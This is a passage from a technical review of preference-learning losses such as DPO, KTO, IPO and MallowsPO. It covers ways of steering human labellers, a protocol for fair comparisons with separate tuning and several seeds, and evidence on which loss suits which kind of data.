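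The researchers tried three ways of steering people towards judging paths by total reward or by regret: displaying that measure for each path, teaching people to calculate it, and changing the wording of the question. The control question was "Which path do you prefer?" The total reward version was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and the regret version was "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The table compares each group with a control group.

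| Change | People in the group | Choices closer to the intended rule? | Better learned reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display total reward | 39 | Yes | Yes |
| Display regret | 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach total reward | 10 | Yes | No |
| Teach regret | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach total reward, then switch games | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach regret, then switch games | 10 | No | Yes |
| Ask about immediate outcomes | 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
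| Ask about decision-making | 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

Displaying the numbers shows that people can be steered, but it isn't practical because a developer who knew the true reward wouldn't need to learn it. Teaching is practical, and in two of the four cases it improved both the choices and the learned reward. The researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning a new game tired people, since that group reported more trouble concentrating. The new game's control group also already followed the regret rule fairly closely, which left less room for improvement.

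Rewording the question is the easiest change and had the smallest effect. When the researchers repeated the test in a version of the game where tunnels moved the vehicle to a random place, neither new question brought people significantly closer to its intended rule. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people consider both the points earned and where the vehicle ended up, but it significantly shifted their choices towards the regret rule.

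These studies are small, and their significance tests compare individual labels, not people. Ten people who each judge 50 pairs give 500 labels, but labels from the same person aren't independent, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest. The researchers looked at performance curves to judge whether the learned rewards had improved, and did not run a formal test.

With this approach, no detector overrules people's choices, though the developer still decides which rule people should follow. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aim to change only how people express their goals, not the goals themselves. They could check the result against the true reward because they had taught that reward to every participant, but a developer collecting opinions about chatbot answers can't make this check.

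Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their methods to be most useful for training language models on tasks with many steps, because the difference between total reward and regret largely disappears when people judge a single answer. But the wording of a question could matter for single answers too. A developer could test this by asking some labellers which answer they prefer and others which is more accurate, using pairs with planted errors. A pilot like this would be worth running before relabelling a whole dataset, because a new question can change people's choices in unintended ways, as the tunnel experiment shows.

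## Comparing the alternatives fairly with standard training

Most of the evidence for KTO, IPO and dispersion-weighted losses comes from the researchers who proposed them. When other teams compare these losses with DPO, the differences are often small, and the ranking changes with the model, the task and the judge. Most comparisons also use labels from AI models or computer programs, so they can show that a loss trains good models but not that it fits human biases.

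### A protocol for comparing losses

To find out whether a new loss improves on DPO, a researcher should:

1. train both losses on the same data from the same starting model, then repeat the comparison on a second dataset
2. tune the learning rate, β and the number of passes through the data separately for each loss, with equally wide searches
3. choose settings on one set of prompts and report results on another
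4. repeat each loss's best settings with several random seeds
5. report answer length, and give win rates with and without a length correction
6. have people as well as models judge the answers
7. measure how well each loss predicts held-out human choices.

The second dataset matters because a dataset can favour one loss over others. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compares methods of choosing which answers to label. One method, DeltaQwen, worked well with DPO but much worse with IPO and SimPO.

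Each loss needs its own settings, as KTO's learning rate shows. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a rate 2 to 10 times DPO's, so KTO may look worse than it is if a researcher runs it at DPO's rate. But in *GAW-PO* (2026), KTO needed half the rate of the other losses (1 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 2 × 10⁻⁶) because higher rates made it worse, so neither ratio is safe to copy. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) reports a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸ for both DPO and KTO, and this shared rate would be a poor basis for ranking them.

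Trying more settings for one method than another also gives it more chances of a lucky run. *ξ-DPO* (2026) lists 3 settings each for DPO and KTO but 24 for SimPO. If the settings make no difference and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 24 runs will still beat the best of 3 by about 1.1 points on average.

The search also has to cover the right range. The lowest β tried for DPO in *ξ-DPO* is 0.01, but Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, found that 0.003 worked best when they trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback. For IPO, 0.001 worked best on all three models they trained to follow instructions, which sets the target gap at 500 nats, compared with 5 nats at the common default of 0.1. On mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B, the best value was 0.05, so a setting that works well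 on one task may work badly on another.

The random seed matters when comparing losses, because two runs with the same loss can differ by more than runs with different losses. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO five times and found a standard deviation of 2.3 points on GSM8K. Two runs of a 3-billion-parameter model scored 16.5% and 12.4%. With a standard deviation of 2.3 points, a researcher needs about 20 runs of each loss to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference. Li also found that changing the seed had no effect in many of the original runs, because the code never passed it to the data shuffler. Identical scores across seeds may therefore indicate a bug rather than a stable method.

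*RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) shows that rankings can depend on response length and the choice of judge. After one pass through the data, KTO beat IPO by 0.8 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 with the length correction and lost by 1.3 points without it. With the correction, DPO led KTO by 2.3 points with GPT-4 as judge but trailed it by 0.5 points with Llama-3-70B. These judges agree with people only 68.5% and 67.5% of the time, according to figures the paper cites.

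Human judges are expensive, partly because detecting small differences requires large samples. If people prefer one model's answers 55% of the time, an 80% chance of detecting this requires about 800 independent comparisons.

Win rates measure how good a model's answers are, not how well its loss describes the labellers. A researcher can test the latter by comparing the model's predictions with held-out human choices. DPO directly gives a predicted probability for each pair, but KTO scores answers one at a time, so the researcher first has to fit a scale that turns a difference in scores into a probability.

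If the aim is to remove a bias, the held-out choices should be ones people made after checking the facts, because a model that successfully corrects the bias may match their original labels less often.

### Eight losses with separate tuning

Gorbatovski and colleagues did the most thorough tuning. They compared eight losses, trying at least six values of β and usually three or four learning rates for each. Four of the losses are pairwise, meaning they depend on the difference between two answers' scores. These are DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization). The other four are pointwise, meaning they raise the chosen answer's score and lower the rejected answer's separately.

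KTO wasn't among the eight, but one of the pointwise losses, APO-Zero, is almost the same. On a preference pair, APO-Zero's formula is, apart from a constant, KTO's with equal weights and the reference point fixed at zero. Its results are therefore a reasonable guide to how a well-tuned KTO would do on pairs.

The first task was to summarise Reddit posts with a 3-billion-parameter model. Seven of the eight losses had win rates between 90.2% and 92.6%, too close to tell apart with 500 test posts. The losses also did about equally well when the team trained a model of this size on UltraFeedback.

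With Llama 3.1 8B, the pairwise losses did better on Arena-Hard, scoring between 19.0% and 21.5%, compared with 13.5% to 17.3% for the pointwise losses. If the type of loss made no difference, the four pairwise losses would take the top four places only 1 time in 70. The pattern was the same with Mistral 7B. In mathematics, the two types did about equally well with a 7-billion-parameter model, but the pairwise losses did better with a 14-billion-parameter one.

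The team appears to have chosen settings using the same benchmarks on which it reported results, which makes every loss look better than it is. But this doesn't explain the pairwise lead on Llama 3.1 8B, because the pointwise losses had more settings to choose from than DPO and IPO did.

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest an explanation. On some prompts, all the answers tend to get high scores, and on others they all get low ones. Adding the same amount to both answers' scores changes a pointwise loss but not a pairwise one. Pointwise training therefore uses some of the network's capacity to adjust the overall level for each prompt, instead of correcting pairs that are in the wrong order. On easy tasks the network has capacity to spare, and on very hard ones it doesn't have enough for either type of loss to do well.

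If this is right, KTO has the same weakness. Its reference point is an average over a batch, so it can't remove a difference in level between prompts. Learning from single answers is useful when pairs don't exist, but may be a disadvantage when they do.

### Rankings at different model sizes

Li compared losses on Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using preference pairs made from the models' own answers to GSM8K problems. IPO and KTO did better than DPO at 1.5 billion parameters and worse at 7 billion. SimPO went from last place to first. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (2025), by Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, compared 17 algorithms in 3,500 runs, but Li points out that it couldn't detect such reversals because it used only one model scale.

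Differences between losses also depended on the test. Across five training methods at 1.5 billion parameters, scores varied by 19.3 points on GSM8K but by only 0.5 points on MATH, a harder test.

Li's settings may account for part of the reversal. Li trained every loss with a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶ and set β to 0.1 for those that have one. SimPO's official implementation uses a β of 10, according to *GAW-PO*, so these settings may be why SimPO did badly on small models. The results at 7 billion parameters also come from one run per loss.

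In a separate experiment, Li trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with 20 different losses, using five seeds for each, and none did significantly better than DPO. KTO's average was 0.7 points higher than DPO's, with a 95% interval of roughly −2.5 to 3.9. This doesn't show that the losses are equivalent, because even ORPO's 4.1-point lead wasn't significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Li also reports that 12 of the 20 methods ended with identical training losses across all five seeds, which is hard to reconcile with their varying accuracies.

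### Dispersion as one component among several

Zhao and colleagues broke the variants of DPO down into seven components, including MallowsPO's dispersion factor, and tested them on Llama3-8B-Instruct. Some of the researchers also worked on MallowsPO, so this isn't an independent test of it. The table shows how many points the factor added to AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates when included in three different methods.

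| Method without the factor | GPT-4 judge, length-corrected | GPT-4 judge, uncorrected | Llama-3-70B judge, length-corrected | Llama-3-70B judge, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.7 | −0.9 | +2.3 | −0.1 |
| DPO with implied rewards divided by answer length | +1.7 | 0.0 | +0.5 | −0.7 |
| The same, with a modified reference model and warm-up | +3.1 | +2.0 | +0.6 | −0.3 |

The 3.1-point gain is large compared with the reported standard deviation of about 0.8 for each score, but it mostly disappears with the other judge. Further tuning of DPO's settings raised its length-corrected score from 41.9% to 43.7%, a bigger gain than the dispersion factor gave in either of the first two rows.

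The same study shows why the number of passes needs tuning. Going from one pass to three, with some further tuning, raised DPO's score from 38.0% to 43.7%, while SimPO's rose only from 48.0% to 48.4%. A comparison after one pass would therefore understate what DPO can do.

The next table shows the results for DPO, IPO, KTO and APO-Zero, which is closely related to KTO. All figures are percentages, and the AlpacaEval scores are length-corrected.

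| Test | DPO | IPO | KTO | APO-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion parameters (Li) | 49.1 | 52.2 | 51.2 | – |
| GSM8K, 7 billion (Li) | 83.9 | 81.4 | 80.2 | – |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, 8 billion, GPT-4 judge (Zhao and colleagues) | 38.0 | 34.8 | 35.6 | – |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, 8 billion, Llama judge (Zhao and colleagues) | 55.5 | 52.7 | 55.9 | – |
| Summaries, 3 billion (Gorbatovski and colleagues) | 91.2 | 91.4 | – | 92.6 |
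| Arena-Hard, 8 billion (Gorbatovski and colleagues) | 19.0 | 19.1 | – | 17.3 |
| Average of six mathematics tests, 14 billion (Gorbatovski and colleagues) | 32.8 | 32.3 | – | 30.8 |

No loss consistently performs best. IPO stays within about half a point of DPO in the study that tuned IPO most widely, but trails DPO by 2 to 3 points in three of the other four rows. KTO beats DPO in two of its four tests.

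### Why AI-made labels can't test a human bias

GPT-4 supplied the ratings in UltraFeedback. In several newer experiments, including *RainbowPO* and *Humanline*, the reward model ArmoRM picked the best and worst of several answers. ArmoRM gives an answer the same score every time, so its choices follow a single ranking for each prompt and include no disagreement between labellers.

If KTO or MallowsPO improves training on labels from the reward model ArmoRM, the improvement can't come from capturing loss aversion or disagreement among labellers. ArmoRM may have learned human biases from its own training data, such as a preference for long answers, but its scores already include these biases, so a standard Bradley–Terry model can fit them. If a language model also judges the results, a loss can score better by matching preferences that ArmoRM and the judge share.

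A better test would be to collect both human and ArmoRM labels for the same pairs of answers, then train a model with each loss on each set of labels. If a loss does well because it fits human biases, its lead over DPO should be larger with the human labels.

Some existing results do rest on human labels. The table lists the main ones.

| Comparison | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| KTO and DPO, Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant | People | Win rates of 72.9% and 62.1% against the dataset's answers |
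| MallowsPO against DPO, Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic HH | GPT-4 | MallowsPO won 50.7% to 57.7% |
| Learned scale for each prompt against a constant scale, HelpSteer3 | Reward model | The learned scale won 57.7% |
| VRPO against DPO, Anthropic dialogues | GPT model | VRPO won 78% to 81% |
| Eight separately tuned losses, Reddit summaries | GPT-4o | Win rates of 87.2% to 92.6%, with seven too close to separate |
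| Mean-variance and Bradley–Terry reward models, MultiPref | Held-out human labels | Accuracy of 66.4% and 66.3% |

KTO's result is the only one in which people both labelled the data and judged a trained model's answers. The gap is about 2.4 standard errors, so it probably isn't due to chance, but it comes from one model and one dataset. It also isn't evidence for loss aversion, because KTO weights gains and losses equally by default.

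### Use in published training recipes

At least one recipe from 2026 uses KTO. In *Bathys*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained agents of 9 and 27 billion parameters to answer hard questions by searching the web. They first trained the models to imitate good searches, then used KTO, and finished with reinforcement learning. KTO suits this task because each search is a long sequence of actions that either succeeds or fails. A search counted as desirable if it was complete and the evidence supported its answer. Wrong answers, timeouts and unnecessary searching counted as undesirable.

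The team chose KTO after comparing it with DPO on 200 questions from BrowseComp, a test of persistent web search.

| Training | 9 billion parameters | 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 53.5% | 65.0% |
| Imitation, then DPO | 49.5% | 63.5% |
| Imitation, then KTO | 57.0% | 66.5% |

The gaps between KTO and DPO are 15 and 6 questions, and either could be due to chance. KTO also made the agents time out more often, with timeouts rising from 15.5% to 26% on the larger model. As the researchers say, the comparison is between whole training recipes, because DPO needed the searches in pairs and KTO didn't.

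Nothing in the recipe depends on human psychology. Its labels describe success at a task rather than human preferences, and it weights the two classes equally. The recipe is a good example of KTO as a practical way to use single labels.

Other training recipes still use DPO, including the one for OLMo 3 7B Instruct, an open model from 2025. *GAW-PO* follows that recipe. It's unclear whether any released model has used a dispersion parameter.

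### Matching the method to the data

Well-tuned DPO is the sensible first baseline for ordinary preference pairs, and SimPO is a worthwhile second. Changing the loss won't help much if the data contain few good answers. Raheja and Pochhi describe other researchers' theorem that offline methods such as DPO and IPO need data covering everything a policy might write, whereas online reinforcement learning only needs data covering what the best policy would write.

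The table matches features of the data to methods. The last column rates the evidence that each method helps with that kind of data, not that it describes human psychology.

| Feature of the data | Method it favours | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs with one label each | DPO, with SimPO as a second baseline | Strong: tuned alternatives have no consistent lead over DPO, except SimPO in some tests |
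| Single answers marked good or bad | KTO with balanced class weights | Moderate: it works with ten times as many bad answers as good ones, but failed in one test at a hundred to one |
| Few votes per pair, nearly all unanimous | IPO or conservative DPO | Strong in theory, weak in practice: IPO does about as well as DPO on real language models |
| Labels flipped at random at a known rate | Robust DPO | Strong in simulation, moderate on real labels |
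| Several labels per pair, with ties and strengths | A reward model with a mean and variance | Moderate for finding disputed pairs, weak for predicting choices better |
| Agreement that varies by prompt, with recorded strengths | A learned scale for each prompt | Moderate: human labels, but one training seed |
| Agreement that varies by prompt, with plain choices only | MallowsPO | Weak: small gains that depend on the judge, and no direct test of its disagreement estimate |
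| Named labellers who judged some of the same pairs | A κ for each labeller | Moderate where there is a right answer, weak for matters of taste |
| A known bias that most labellers share | A bias detector that lowers κ or filters labels | Weak: simulated preferences only |
| Cycles that persist when labellers repeat their choices | The general preference model | Strong on artificial cycles, but little evidence that human data contain them |
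| Fixed answers written by other models | Humanline syncing | Moderate: good results from one team, with no independent replication |
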